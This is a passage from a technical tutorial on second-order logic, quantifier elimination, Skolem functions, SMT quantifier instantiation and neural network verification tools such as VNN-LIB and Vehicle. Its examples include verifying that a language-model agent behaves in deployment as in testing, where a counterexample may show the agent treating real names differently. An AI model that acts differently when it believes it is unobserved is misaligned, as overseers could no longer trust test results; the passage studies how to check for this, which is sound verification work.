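Here G is Start. In the remaining condition, Safe occurs only once, in a premise, so it occurs negatively. Replacing it with Start gives ∀s (Start(s) → ¬Bad(s)), which means that no starting state is bad. A rule for a language-model agent can have the same form. For example, "There is an allowlist that includes everyone the task requires the agent to email and nobody outside the company" reduces to "the task requires no email to anyone outside the company".

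The set that verifiers normally need must meet one more condition, that no step leaves it:

∀s ∀s′ (Safe(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → Safe(s′)).

Safe now occurs both negatively and positively, so we cannot leave this condition in F. If we move it into the lower bound, we get

∀s′ ((Start(s′) ∨ ∃s (Safe(s) ∧ Step(s, s′))) → Safe(s′)),

and G contains Safe, which the lemma forbids. The reasoning behind the lemma breaks down as well. For the doubling counter, the smallest set that contains the starting state is {2}, but the first step leads to 4. Trying Safe = Start anyway gives a sound check that is not complete. It rejects the counter, although the even numbers would have worked.

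A later version of the lemma, which Wernhard credits to Nonnengart and Szałas, allows P to occur positively in G. The replacement for P is then the least fixed point of G, the smallest set that meets the lower bound. For the counter, we start from {2} and add successors to get {2, 4}, then {2, 4, 8}, and so on without end. In general, this set contains exactly the reachable states, and the formula becomes "no reachable state is bad". The equivalence is exact, but the resulting formula needs a fixed-point operator because first-order formulas cannot express reachability in general.

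Hetzl and Kloibhofer prove that a least solution of this kind exists for every formula in a class that covers such conditions. They also show why the least solution may be the wrong one to look for. The counter's least solution is the set of powers of two, which linear arithmetic cannot define. The larger set of even numbers also works, and the short formula ∃w (w + w = v) defines it. A search for Safe can therefore succeed with a larger set when linear arithmetic cannot define the smallest one.

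### Elimination algorithms and how they fail

Finding a first-order equivalent for a formula that quantifies over properties is called second-order quantifier elimination. Gabbay and Ohlbach introduced one of the main algorithms, SCAN, in 1992. It derives the necessary consequences of the formula, then deletes every clause that mentions the property being eliminated. For example, to eliminate Safe from "every starting state is in Safe" and "no state in Safe is bad", it derives "no starting state is bad" and deletes the two premises.

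If we add the condition that no step leaves Safe, SCAN never finishes. It derives that no starting state is bad, that no state one step away is bad, and so on. The infinite list is equivalent to the original formula. Cutting it off at k steps gives a reduction that is complete but not sound, because the first bad state may be k + 1 steps away.

DLS, named after Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, rewrites a formula until Ackermann's lemma applies. It always stops, but it may report failure. This can happen when it cannot separate the positive from the negative occurrences of the property, or cannot remove auxiliary functions it introduced. An extension, DLS*, also uses the fixed-point version of the lemma.

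Some second-order formulas have no first-order equivalent, and no algorithm is guaranteed to find one whenever it exists. If DLS fails, or SCAN is stopped before it finishes, that is therefore not evidence that the requirement has no first-order equivalent, or that the agent violates it.

Elimination alone also does not give the engineer the set. *Computing Witnesses Using the SCAN Algorithm* (Achammer, Hetzl and Schmidt, 2026) extends SCAN so that it can return a formula for the eliminated property, called a witness. In one of the paper's examples, the property must hold of an object a and may hold only of objects in B. Both "being equal to a" and "being in B" are witnesses. By the same reasoning, Safe in the version without steps can be either Start or "not bad". An engineer can put the witness back into the requirement and check the result separately with a first-order prover. Some formulas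 have a first-order equivalent but no witness, so the extended method covers fewer cases than elimination alone.

### Finite domains

If there are only finitely many individuals, every quantifier over sets of them can be eliminated. A set either contains a given state or does not, so a model with 20 states has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of states. "There exists a set" becomes a disjunction of 1,048,576 cases, and "for all sets" becomes a conjunction of the same number. The number of functions and relations grows faster. There are about 1.1 trillion strategies that choose one of four actions in each of 20 states, and the number of binary relations on the states has 121 digits.

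Often we don't have to list every possible set. To find Safe in a model with 20 states, we can give the solver 20 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each state. The unknown must be "yes" for each starting state and "no" for each bad state, and whenever a step leads from s to s′, a "yes" for s must imply a "yes" for s′. There are at most 400 steps, so the formula is small, and "satisfiable" means that the solver has found the set. We can handle "there exists" this way because 20 yes-or-no values fully describe any set of these states. Even a crude version of ACAS Xu, with each of its five measurements rounded to ten levels, needs only 100,000 unknowns, although the number of possible sets has more than 30,000 digits.

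The expansion becomes large again when quantifiers alternate. Suppose a requirement has the form "for every set X there is a set Y". Because Y may depend on X, a direct expansion needs 20 new unknowns for each X, or 20,971,520 in all.

The expansion is exact for the finite model. If the 20 states are ranges of a motor's speed, the result holds for the motor only if the model includes every step the motor could take from any speed in a range. Such a model usually includes steps that the motor never takes, so the overall reduction is sound for "never reaches a bad state" but not complete.

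### Skolem functions

Alternations between first-order quantifiers also have an exact translation, which introduces a function:

∀x ∃y F(x, y) is equivalent to ∃h ∀x F(x, h(x)).

The function h, called a Skolem function after the logician Thoralf Skolem, picks a suitable y for each x. The new formula no longer alternates quantifiers over individuals, but it is second-order because it quantifies over functions.

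Wernhard notes that the leading "there exists h" can be dropped when a solver is trying to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. This leaves h as an uninterpreted symbol, and provers do it routinely. We did the same when we declared P in the testing requirement, except that no "for all" preceded P. In a claim that we want to prove, "there exists h" has to stay, so the solver would need to find a whole function. The check becomes first-order once somebody supplies that function.

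Suppose a motor's speed is off by d, with |d| ≤ 2, and a correction a may be at most 3 in size. We want a correction to exist that brings the error down to 0.5:

∀d ∃a (|d| ≤ 2 → (|a| ≤ 3 ∧ |d + a| ≤ 0.5)).

If we supply h(d) = −d, the formula to check is ∀d (|d| ≤ 2 → (|−d| ≤ 3 ∧ |d − d| ≤ 0.5)), which a solver proves immediately. If we supply h(d) = −2d, the check fails because the correction at d = 2 would be −4, which exceeds the limit of 3 in magnitude, but the requirement is still true. Checking one particular function is therefore sound but not complete, though some function passes whenever the requirement holds.

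A trained policy π is a candidate for h. Replacing a with π(d) gives a formula without quantifier alternation that a neural network verifier can check. If the formula holds, then a suitable correction always exists and, as the engineers usually wanted to know, this policy finds one.

The method also works for runs. The requirement that an agent behaves in deployment as it does in testing was ∀t ∃t′ (Deploy(t) → (Test(t′) ∧ t ≈ t′)). For a language-model agent, h might take the record of a deployment run and replace the customer's real name with the placeholder that the tests use. The check is then

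∀t (Deploy(t) → (Test(h(t)) ∧ t ≈ h(t))).

Most of the verification effort goes into Test(h(t)), which requires that the agent could have produced the altered record during testing. A counterexample may mean that the agent treats real names differently, or only that h maps that run to the wrong record.

As *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers* (2024) explains, a HyperLTL formula holds exactly when Skolem functions exist for its "there exists" runs. Each function takes as input the "for all" runs that come before it. One way to obtain these functions is to play a game in which one side builds the required run step by step. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) proves that a winning strategy yields Skolem functions, so winning the game is a sound check. But the requirement can hold even when no winning strategy exists, because a Skolem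 function receives the whole run t, while the player must choose each step after seeing only the steps of t so far. For example, if t′ has to begin with the action that t takes at its second step, a Skolem function can copy that action from t, but the player has to guess it.

The translated formula can serve as a training objective. *HypRL* (2025) applies Skolem functions to requirements that quantify over runs with "for all" and "there exists", then searches for policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the resulting formula. A high probability does not prove that the requirement holds on every run, so the trained policies still need to be checked separately.

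## What first-order formulas cannot say and what replaces it

Neither the basic form of Ackermann's lemma nor the SCAN algorithm could eliminate the set Safe once the requirement included the condition that no step leaves Safe. Any other algorithm that outputs a first-order formula would also fail, because no first-order formula is equivalent to that requirement.

### Reaching a bad state

For any fixed number of steps, a first-order formula can express that a system can reach a bad state in exactly that many steps. For two steps, the formula is

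β₂ = ∃s₀ ∃s₁ ∃s₂ (Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ Step(s₁, s₂) ∧ Bad(s₂)).

No first-order formula built from Start, Step and Bad is true of exactly those systems that can reach a bad state in some finite number of steps. Suppose R were such a formula, and take the infinite list R, ¬β₀, ¬β₁, ¬β₂, and so on, where βₙ is true of the systems that can reach a bad state in n steps. Any finite part of this list is true of some system. If N is the largest index in that part, one such system is a chain of states whose only bad state lies N + 1 steps from the start. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, if every finite part of a list of formulas is true of some system, the whole list is true of some system. That system can reach a bad state in some number n of steps, because R is true of it, which contradicts ¬βₙ. There is also no first-order formula for "never reaches a bad state", since its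 negation would be R.

The compactness theorem follows from Gödel's completeness theorem. If no system satisfied the whole list, there would be a proof of a contradiction from it. Proofs are finite, so this one would use only finitely many formulas from the list, and no system would satisfy all of those.

The result shows that no single formula works for all systems. But for a model with 20 states, β₀ ∨ β₁ ∨ … ∨ β₁₉ expresses reachability, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. A formula with addition and multiplication of whole numbers can encode a finite run as a single number and so express reachability, but no algorithm can decide the truth of all such formulas.

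The compactness argument does not work if we only consider finite systems, because the system it produces may be infinite. For example, take the formulas "there are at least n states", one for each n. Any finitely many of them are true together in some finite system, but they are not all true in any finite system. To prove limits for finite systems, logicians use Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games instead. Two players compare two systems over n rounds. In each round, Player I picks a state in either system and Player II picks a state in the other. Player II wins if the states picked in one system match those picked in the other, round by round, in which ones are starting states, which ones are bad, and which pairs are equal or joined by a step. If Player II can always win, every formula with at most n nested quantifiers has the same truth value in both systems.

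Two systems each consist of two separate chains of equal length. In the first system, the chain from the starting state ends in a bad state, and the other chain, which no run enters, ends harmlessly. In the second, the two endings are swapped, so only the first system can reach a bad state. To show the difference, Player I can pick the starting state, the bad state, the midpoint between them, the midpoint of one half, and so on. Each round only halves the gap, so on chains much longer than 2ⁿ steps, an n-round game ends before any two of these picks are neighbours. Player II wins by answering picks near an end with the state at the same distance from the matching end. A first-order formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers, so it cannot distinguish the two systems when the chains are long enough.

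### A report at every even step

Suppose that an agent must send its operator a status report at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may send more reports in between. The usual language for requirements on single runs is linear temporal logic (LTL), which HyperLTL extends with variables for runs. Its operators include G ("at every step from now on"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that LTL cannot express this requirement. Writing p for "the agent reports", a tempting attempt is

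p ∧ G (p → X ¬p) ∧ G (¬p → X p).

This formula also forbids reports at odd steps, so it rejects an agent that reports at every step, although that agent meets the requirement.

For the proof, let rᵢ be the run in which the agent reports at every step except step i. It meets the requirement exactly when i is odd. Wolper shows that an LTL formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on every rᵢ with i > n, working up from the smallest formulas:

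- The formula p depends only on step 0, and the agent reports there in all these runs.
- "And" and "not" cannot create a difference if their parts have none.
- X f is true on rᵢ exactly when f is true on rᵢ₋₁, and f has one X fewer.
- G f requires f on rᵢ and on whatever remains after we drop the first step, the first two steps, and so on. The remainders down to rₙ₊₁ all give f the same value, and from rₙ onwards they are the same for every i. U works similarly.

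The formula therefore cannot separate rₙ₊₁ from rₙ₊₂, and exactly one of those two runs meets the requirement.

Adding a quantifier over sets of steps solves the problem:

∃E (E(0) ∧ ∀i (E(i + 1) ↔ ¬E(i)) ∧ ∀i (E(i) → p(i))).

Only the set of even numbers satisfies the first two conditions. A second-order formula is called monadic if its second-order quantifiers range only over sets, and not over relations or functions. An engineer whose model checker accepts only LTL can get the same effect by adding a bit to the model that starts at 1 and flips at every step, then checking G (bit → p). The translation is sound and complete because the bit has only one possible history.

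What a first-order formula can express also depends on its vocabulary. Wolper cites a 1968 theorem by Hans Kamp that LTL expresses exactly what first-order formulas can express about steps using only their order. With addition, the first-order formula ∀i p(i + i) states the requirement that p hold at every even step. But Elad, Murali and Shoham (2025) point out in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that integers combined with uninterpreted functions can already express multiplication, which rules out a complete proof procedure.

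On finite sequences, monadic second-order logic defines exactly the properties that a finite automaton can recognise (*Monadic Monadic Second Order Logic*, 2022). An automaton reads the events one by one and remembers only which of its finitely many states it is in. A formula can describe the automaton's run with one set for each state, containing the steps at which the automaton is in that state. Conversely, a program can turn any monadic second-order formula into an automaton, which gives an algorithm for deciding such formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method also works for infinite sequences.

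The algorithm can be extremely slow. A quantifier "there exists X" makes the automaton guess, and negating the result generally requires a new automaton that tracks sets of the old one's states. Ten states can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and another round of guessing and negating can produce 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Each further alternation can add another exponential, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time, and the problem is called non-elementary. Wolper notes that this already holds for first-order formulas about the order of steps, whereas deciding whether an LTL formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, although the two languages express the same properties. The running time can grow this much because a short formula can describe a huge automaton. The formula for the status reports needs an automaton with only a few states. Wolper also extends LTL with an operator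 for each pattern that a simple kind of grammar can generate. The extended logic can express "every even step" and is still PSPACE-complete.

Requirements that LTL cannot express can also need an agent with memory. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that if agents can achieve an automaton-recognisable property without memory in every environment where they can achieve it at all, then LTL can express that property. So for any automaton-recognisable requirement that LTL cannot express, there is some environment where a policy with memory succeeds but every policy that sees only the current state fails.

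### What second-order logic gains and loses

The English sentence "Some critics admire only one another", known as the Geach–Kaplan sentence, can be written as a second-order formula but not as a first-order one. Second-order logic can also describe the natural numbers exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that every structure satisfying the induction axiom and two short axioms about "+1" is a copy of the natural numbers. No list of first-order axioms can do this, again because of compactness.

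Second-order logic also has no complete proof system under standard semantics, where set variables range over all subsets of the domain, because it can describe the natural numbers exactly. Let A be the second-order axioms for the natural numbers together with definitions of addition and multiplication. A statement φ of arithmetic is true exactly when A → φ is valid. If some proof system could prove all valid second-order formulas and no others, a program could search its proofs until it found one of A → φ or A → ¬φ. The program would then decide every question of arithmetic, including whether a given program halts, which no program can do. Every sound prover therefore misses some valid second-order formulas, whereas Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a sound proof system that proves every valid first-order formula.

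In 1974, Ronald Fagin proved that, on finite structures, formulas of the form "there exist relations X₁, …, Xₖ such that φ", with φ first-order, express exactly the properties in NP. Every property expressed this way is in NP because the relations serve as the certificate, and checking a fixed first-order formula on a finite structure takes polynomial time. Conversely, every NP property can be expressed this way because the relations can record the whole computation of a machine that checks certificates.

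Engineers can use Fagin's theorem to decide what kind of solver to try. The search for the set Safe in a finite model has the form the theorem requires, so a solver for yes-or-no unknowns could handle it. The shutdown requirement ∀σ ∀s Off(σ, s) begins with "for all strategies", so its negation has that form and the requirement is in coNP. Alternating quantifiers over relations leads to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. All these complexity bounds are in terms of the number of states, and a controller with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states.

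### Henkin semantics

In 1950, Leon Henkin showed how to recover a complete proof system by letting second-order variables range over a chosen collection of sets. This turns second-order logic into first-order logic with two or more kinds of individuals, called sorts. For requirements about steps and sets of steps, the translation goes as follows:

1. Introduce one sort for steps and another for sets of steps. Both kinds of variable are now first-order.
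2. Replace every X(n) with In(n, X), where In is an ordinary relation between a step and a set.
3. Add an axiom that two sets with the same members are equal.
4. Add the comprehension axioms. For every formula φ(n) in which X does not occur, there is an axiom ∃X ∀n (In(n, X) ↔ φ(n)), which guarantees that the steps with property φ form a set.

Relations and functions get their own sorts in the same way, and the usual definition also adds axioms of choice. Henkin proved that a sentence can be proved from these axioms exactly when it is true in every structure that satisfies them.

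The translation is sound but not complete. A proof found this way also holds under standard semantics, because the collection of all sets satisfies the axioms and therefore everything they imply. A counterexample may be spurious, because it may come from a structure whose collection lacks the set that would have ruled it out.

Consider an agent with an alarm that is off at step 0 and that no step switches on:

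¬Alarm(0) and ∀n (¬Alarm(n) → ¬Alarm(n + 1)).

We want to conclude ∀n ¬Alarm(n). Suppose that the axioms about steps state only that 0 comes after no step, that different steps have different successors, and that every step except 0 has a predecessor. The structure in the following table satisfies all of them:

| Part of the structure | Steps | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Off |
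| Extra steps | …, b − 1, b, b + 1, … | On |

The extra steps form a chain without a beginning. The alarm never switches on at any of them, because it was already on at the step before b, the step before that, and so on forever. The conclusion fails at b, but no run reaches b, because b is not a finite number of steps from 0.

The induction axiom, which quantifies over sets, does not by itself rule out the structure in the table. If the collection of sets contains only the empty set and the set of all steps, the axiom is true and the alarm is still on at b. Adding the comprehension axiom for φ(n) = ¬Alarm(n) rules the structure out. It requires the steps with the alarm off to form a set, and this set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not b, which contradicts the induction axiom. A first-order prover can then derive that the alarm never sounds. If a tool lets the user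 choose the comprehension axioms, leaving this one out brings back the spurious counterexample.

Even with every comprehension axiom, some spurious counterexamples remain. Suppose an agent checks all proofs from these axioms, one per step, and sounds an alarm if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm never sounds, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. So some structure satisfies all of them but has the alarm sound at a non-standard step. We can test a reported counterexample by looking for an ordinary number of steps after which the violation occurs and replaying the run on the real system.

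### Logic or set theory

The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". *Henkin on Nominalism and Higher-Order Logic* (Fernandes, 2022) summarises the objection as being that second-order logic is committed to the existence of sets, and to more sets than its language can refer to. The strongest evidence for Quine's view is a second-order sentence, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that has a model exactly if the continuum hypothesis is true. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of sets of real numbers.

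George Boolos replied that second-order quantifiers can be read as plurals. Someone who says "There are some critics who admire only one another" must believe in critics, but need not also believe in a set of them. Stewart Shapiro argued that second-order logic is worth its commitments because it can capture mathematicians' understanding of "the natural numbers" as one definite structure, which first-order axioms cannot. The Encyclopedia adds that the axioms of second-order logic are true even in a domain with a single individual, so they do not by themselves prove that many sets exist.

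Both sides agree on what has been proved from the comprehension axioms, and their dispute affects requirements that nobody has proved or refuted. On Shapiro's view, such a requirement is still definitely true or false of the agent, and a counterexample at step b is wrong because b is not a natural number. A follower of Quine can also reject b by appealing to set theory, but would list the assumptions about sets next to the result of the check.

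How much this dispute matters depends on the domain. In a finite model, we can list every set of states, so there is nothing to dispute. Statements about whole step numbers are also safe in practice, since hardly anyone in the debate denies that an agent either reaches a bad state after finitely many steps or never does. The dispute matters most for "every set of inputs" when inputs are real numbers, because most sets of real numbers have no description in any language. Engineers rarely mean those sets and can avoid the problem by quantifying over a family they can describe, such as boxes given by upper and lower bounds.

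### What an SMT solver does with quantifiers

SMT solvers work mainly with quantifier-free formulas. They handle "for all x" by substituting particular values for x, a technique called quantifier instantiation. *Sundance* (2026), which describes a solver built for program verification, reports that quantifiers dominate the queries in that field and that the solver mostly searches for the instances that complete a proof.

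The commonest method uses triggers, patterns that tell the solver when to substitute. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give this example:

∀x f(x + 1) > f(x), f(0) > 0, f(3) < 0.

We can read f(x) as an agent's total spending after x steps. The trigger f(x) matches f(0) in the query, so the solver substitutes 0 for x and obtains f(1) > f(0). This contains the new term f(1), so the solver substitutes 1, then 2, and reaches a contradiction with f(3) < 0. Without the condition f(3) < 0, there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on forever. Solvers therefore limit the length of substitution chains and return "unknown" when they reach the limit without a proof.

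A badly chosen trigger can keep a verifier from finding a simple proof. In an example from *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), a program assumes that every element of a sequence is even, with "is_even(element i)" as the trigger. The verifier cannot prove a true assertion about element 3 because that expression never occurs for element 3. The proof succeeds when the trigger is "element i".

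The second method, model-based instantiation, works from candidate counterexamples. As *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) describes it, the solver first builds a structure that satisfies the quantifier-free part of the query, then checks whether the quantified formulas hold in it. If one fails for some value, the solver adds the instance for that value and tries again. Given ∀x f(x) ≥ 0 and f(3) = 5, it might try the function that is 5 everywhere, find no violation and answer "satisfiable". Triggers alone cannot justify that answer, because running out of matches does not show the quantified formula is true.

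The solver's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Cebeci and colleagues add to the spending query a second rule that produces f(2) directly from f(0) but counts as three levels of substitution. The solver may then record f(2) as two or three levels deep, depending on the order of its search. With a limit of three, one order gives "unsatisfiable" and the other "unknown". Their new way of counting levels, part of the solver Z3 since version 5.0, removed 94% of such changes on a set of queries known for unstable results.

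Neither method can prove the alarm example. From the negated conclusion Alarm(k), the solver can derive Alarm(k − 1), Alarm(k − 2) and so on as long as k is large enough, and no finite number of substitutions excludes a larger k. The user has to supply the induction by submitting two queries, one checking that the alarm is off at step 0 and the other that a step from any state with the alarm off leaves it off. Each query needs only a few instances. The user or the surrounding tool then applies the induction principle outside the solver to conclude that the alarm is off at every step. The second query fails if a step can turn the alarm on from a state that never occurs, in which case the user must first find a stronger claim, called an inductive invariant.

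Murali, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, explain such failures for tools that unfold recursive definitions and pass the result to a solver. They prove that, for a broad class of definitions, this method proves exactly the theorems that hold in all first-order models, including non-standard ones. For example, a search through a sorted list can stop as soon as it passes the place where the number should be. This search finds exactly the numbers in the list, but the method cannot prove it. The theorem is false in a non-standard model where an endless list 0, 0, 0, … has {0, −1} as its set of elements, because the search never finds −1. The recursive definition allows this set because it requires only that a list's set consist of the first number and the elements of the set for the rest, which here also contains −1. Requiring every list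 to have a length does not rule out such models, since the length may be a non-standard number, but the method can prove the theorem if the user supplies a lemma proved by induction. An agent's event log is also a list, so the same problem can arise in a proof that a filter finds every forbidden entry.

An "unknown" can therefore have several causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What the user can try |
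|---|---|
| No term matches the trigger | Choose another trigger, or add an assertion that mentions the missing term |
| The chain of substitutions is too long | Raise the limit, or prove an intermediate fact first |
| The claim needs induction | Prove the starting case and the step in separate queries |
| All counterexamples are infinite | Look for a missing axiom or lemma that excludes them |

For the last case, *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) proposes limiting the substitutions. The solver then returns finite structures that approximate a counterexample, and if these keep growing as the limit rises, an infinite counterexample may exist. Elad and colleagues search for infinite counterexamples directly, by describing them with finitely many symbols. They tested their tool on more than 700 problems about programs that use linked data structures,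 and it found counterexamples for many. In some of these problems, the claim being checked does hold for real programs, because their memory is finite. The infinite counterexample then shows the user which fact about finite memory the proof still lacks.

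## Writing queries for neural network verifiers and counting their cost

SMT solvers often get stuck on quantifiers. Neural network verifiers avoid this problem by accepting only quantifier-free queries, so an engineer has to translate a first-order requirement into one or more such queries. Compilers can do much of this translation, but they reject some requirements. The quantifiers in the original requirement also determine how hard the check can become, especially if they range over the network's weights as well as its inputs.

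### The query language VNN-LIB

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query starts with a version number, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions about their inputs, outputs and hidden layers. Take the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs. Without the version line, the negated output bound for inputs between 0 and 1 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
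  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

X[0] and X[1] are the inputs x₁ and x₂, and Y[0] is the output y. No inputs satisfy all the assertions at once, so the query is unsatisfiable and the output bound holds.

Assertions can use "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, but the grammar has no "not" or "implies". To check "if x₁ is below 0.2, the output is at most 0.5", an engineer has to negate the property by hand and assert both x₁ < 0.2 and y > 0.5.

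The query declares only the shapes and number types of the network's inputs and outputs. The user passes the network itself, including its weights, to the verifier as a separate file, normally in ONNX format. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order, so engineers can export the network again under different internal names without editing the query. Hidden layers are an exception, because the query refers to them by their names in the model file.

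Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. Engineers who needed more had to merge several networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Roy and colleagues list three further defects. The language had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. Users could not state which number type the solver should use. The language also had no formal definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver or a query-generating tool was correct.

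In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and mark two of them as the same model, or as models with the same structure and different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. The solver can then apply results about one network to the other. Requirements that compare several runs need this feature.

The meaning of a query still depends on what the network file computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes. A verification result should thus record both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. Solvers may support only part of the new language, and other tools can check which part through a standard command-line interface.

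### Compiling a richer specification

Engineers would like to write requirements in physical units, with quantifiers, and leave the queries to a compiler. Vehicle is a specification language with such a compiler. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain the algorithm with this formula:

∃a₀ ∃a₁ (a₀ > 0 ∧ a₁ > 0 ∧ f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0).

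A compiler for SMT solvers could simply declare a₀ and a₁ as extra variables. VNN-LIB has variables only for the values inside the network, so a₀ and a₁ have to disappear. The compiler proceeds in three steps:

1. It replaces the application of f with new variables, x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and y for the output, and notes that x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.
2. It solves these equations for the user's variables, which gives a₀ = ½(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = ½(x₀ − x₁).
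3. It substitutes the solutions into the remaining conditions. The query is then ½(x₀ + x₁) > 0, ½(x₀ − x₁) > 0 and y > 0.

If the verifier returns x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 1, the equations from step 2 translate this back into a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1.

For a formula that begins with "for all", the compiler negates it, compiles the result as a "there exists" formula and reverses the answer. When a specification joins several such formulas with "and" or "or", the compiler produces a tree of queries. Vehicle compiled the full ACAS Xu specification into 42 queries in about half a second.

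Solving the equations can be slow because ordinary elimination takes about n³ steps for n variables, or 482 million for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole list of numbers at once and solves for single entries only if that fails. In Daggitt and colleagues' tests on robustness and monotonicity, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which ranged from 100 to 6,000. When they forced the compiler to work entry by entry, robustness specifications quickly became impractical, even for fairly small networks.

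The compiler also removes duplicate copies of a network. Compiling f(a) > 0 ∧ f(a) < 1 naively would produce two copies of f, and extra copies can increase the solving time exponentially. Vehicle merges two copies if their inputs are provably equal, even when the equality follows only from another condition in the specification.

Two restrictions remain. The first is that quantifiers must not alternate. The compiler moves negations inwards and reports an error if it then finds a "for all" inside a "there exists". The formula ∃x₁ ¬∃x₂ (f(x₁, x₂) > 1) contains only "there exists", but the negation turns the inner quantifier into "for all", so Vehicle rejects it. *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (2023), an earlier paper on Vehicle, describes how the type checker can explain such a rejection meaningfully to the user. Here the explanation has to trace the error back to the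 negation, because the user never wrote "for all".

The second restriction is that the network's inputs must determine the user's variables. Normalisation causes no trouble. If the network receives x = (speed − 300)/100, the compiler recovers speed = 100x + 300. But in

∃a ∃b (a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ f(a + b) > 0)

there are two variables and only one input. The compiler can replace b with x − a, but then no equation is left for a, and the published algorithm stops with an error. The user can rewrite the conditions on a and b as x > 0, which is equivalent for real numbers. How much the compiler accepts also depends on its equation solver. A linear one cannot handle f(a·a), while a quadratic one finds two solutions, and the compiler then has to treat them separately.

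CAISAR is another platform for specifying and verifying neural networks, with a specification language based on WhyML. According to Daggitt and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, CAISAR and the similar tool DNNV put stricter limits on what users can do to variables before passing them to a network, do not let users place quantifiers freely, and allow only one application of one network per specification. CAISAR's compilation algorithm is unpublished. These limits matter for requirements in physical units or about two networks, but not for a simple output bound on one network.

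### A ReLU network as a formula

The cost of a query depends on the kind of arithmetic the network needs. For the small maximum network, let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the values of the three hidden neurons. The following formula is true of exactly the values that occur when the network runs:

((x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂))
∧ ((x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (x₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = x₂))
∧ ((−x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (−x₂ > 0 ∧ h₃ = −x₂))
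∧ y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

The formula N(x, h, y), which encodes the network, is in linear real arithmetic, also called real addition. Each additional neuron adds one more piece of the same kind, so the formula grows in proportion to the network.

The variables h and y don't add quantifier alternations, because the inputs determine their values. We can write the output bound as ∀x ∀h ∀y (N(x, h, y) → y ≤ 1), which uses only universal quantifiers.

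Each neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a program can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, since a list of on and off states is a short certificate. But the number of possible lists doubles with each added neuron. Three neurons have 8 lists, while 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one by one.

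Verifiers reduce this number by computing bounds first. With inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron may be on or off. The second neuron outputs x₂, and the third always outputs 0. Adding the largest possible value of each neuron gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove y ≤ 1. The verifier then splits on the first neuron. If it is on, y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, and if it is off, y = x₂. Both are at most 1, so one split completes the proof.

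If x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ is at least 0.5, the first neuron is always off, so no split is needed. Smaller input ranges leave fewer neurons undecided. This helps explain why a verifier may succeed on robustness around one image but time out on a requirement that covers all inputs of the same network.

### How the quantifiers determine the cost

Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that, for any fixed k, deciding formulas of real addition with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, where a block is a run of neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind. Wurm points out that every requirement on a ReLU network that quantifies only over inputs is such a formula, so its number of blocks gives an upper bound on its complexity. A particular requirement could be easier than this bound, so hardness needs a separate proof.

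Checking a requirement with one block of "for all" is in coNP. Wurm shows that some of these requirements are as hard as any problem in coNP by turning a formula over yes-or-no variables, with m clauses that must all be true, into a network. The network has one input per variable and computes M, the number of true clauses. Allowing inputs other than 0 and 1 doesn't affect the result, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers M. A final neuron computes max(M − (m − 1), 0), which is positive for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast method for checking that a network always outputs 0 would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

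The same network shows that non-dependence on a secret is coNP-complete. If every input is secret, non-dependence means the output is constant, and this network's output is constant exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and subtracts it inside an additional neuron. If the original output can be positive, raising t can lower the new output, which violates monotonicity.

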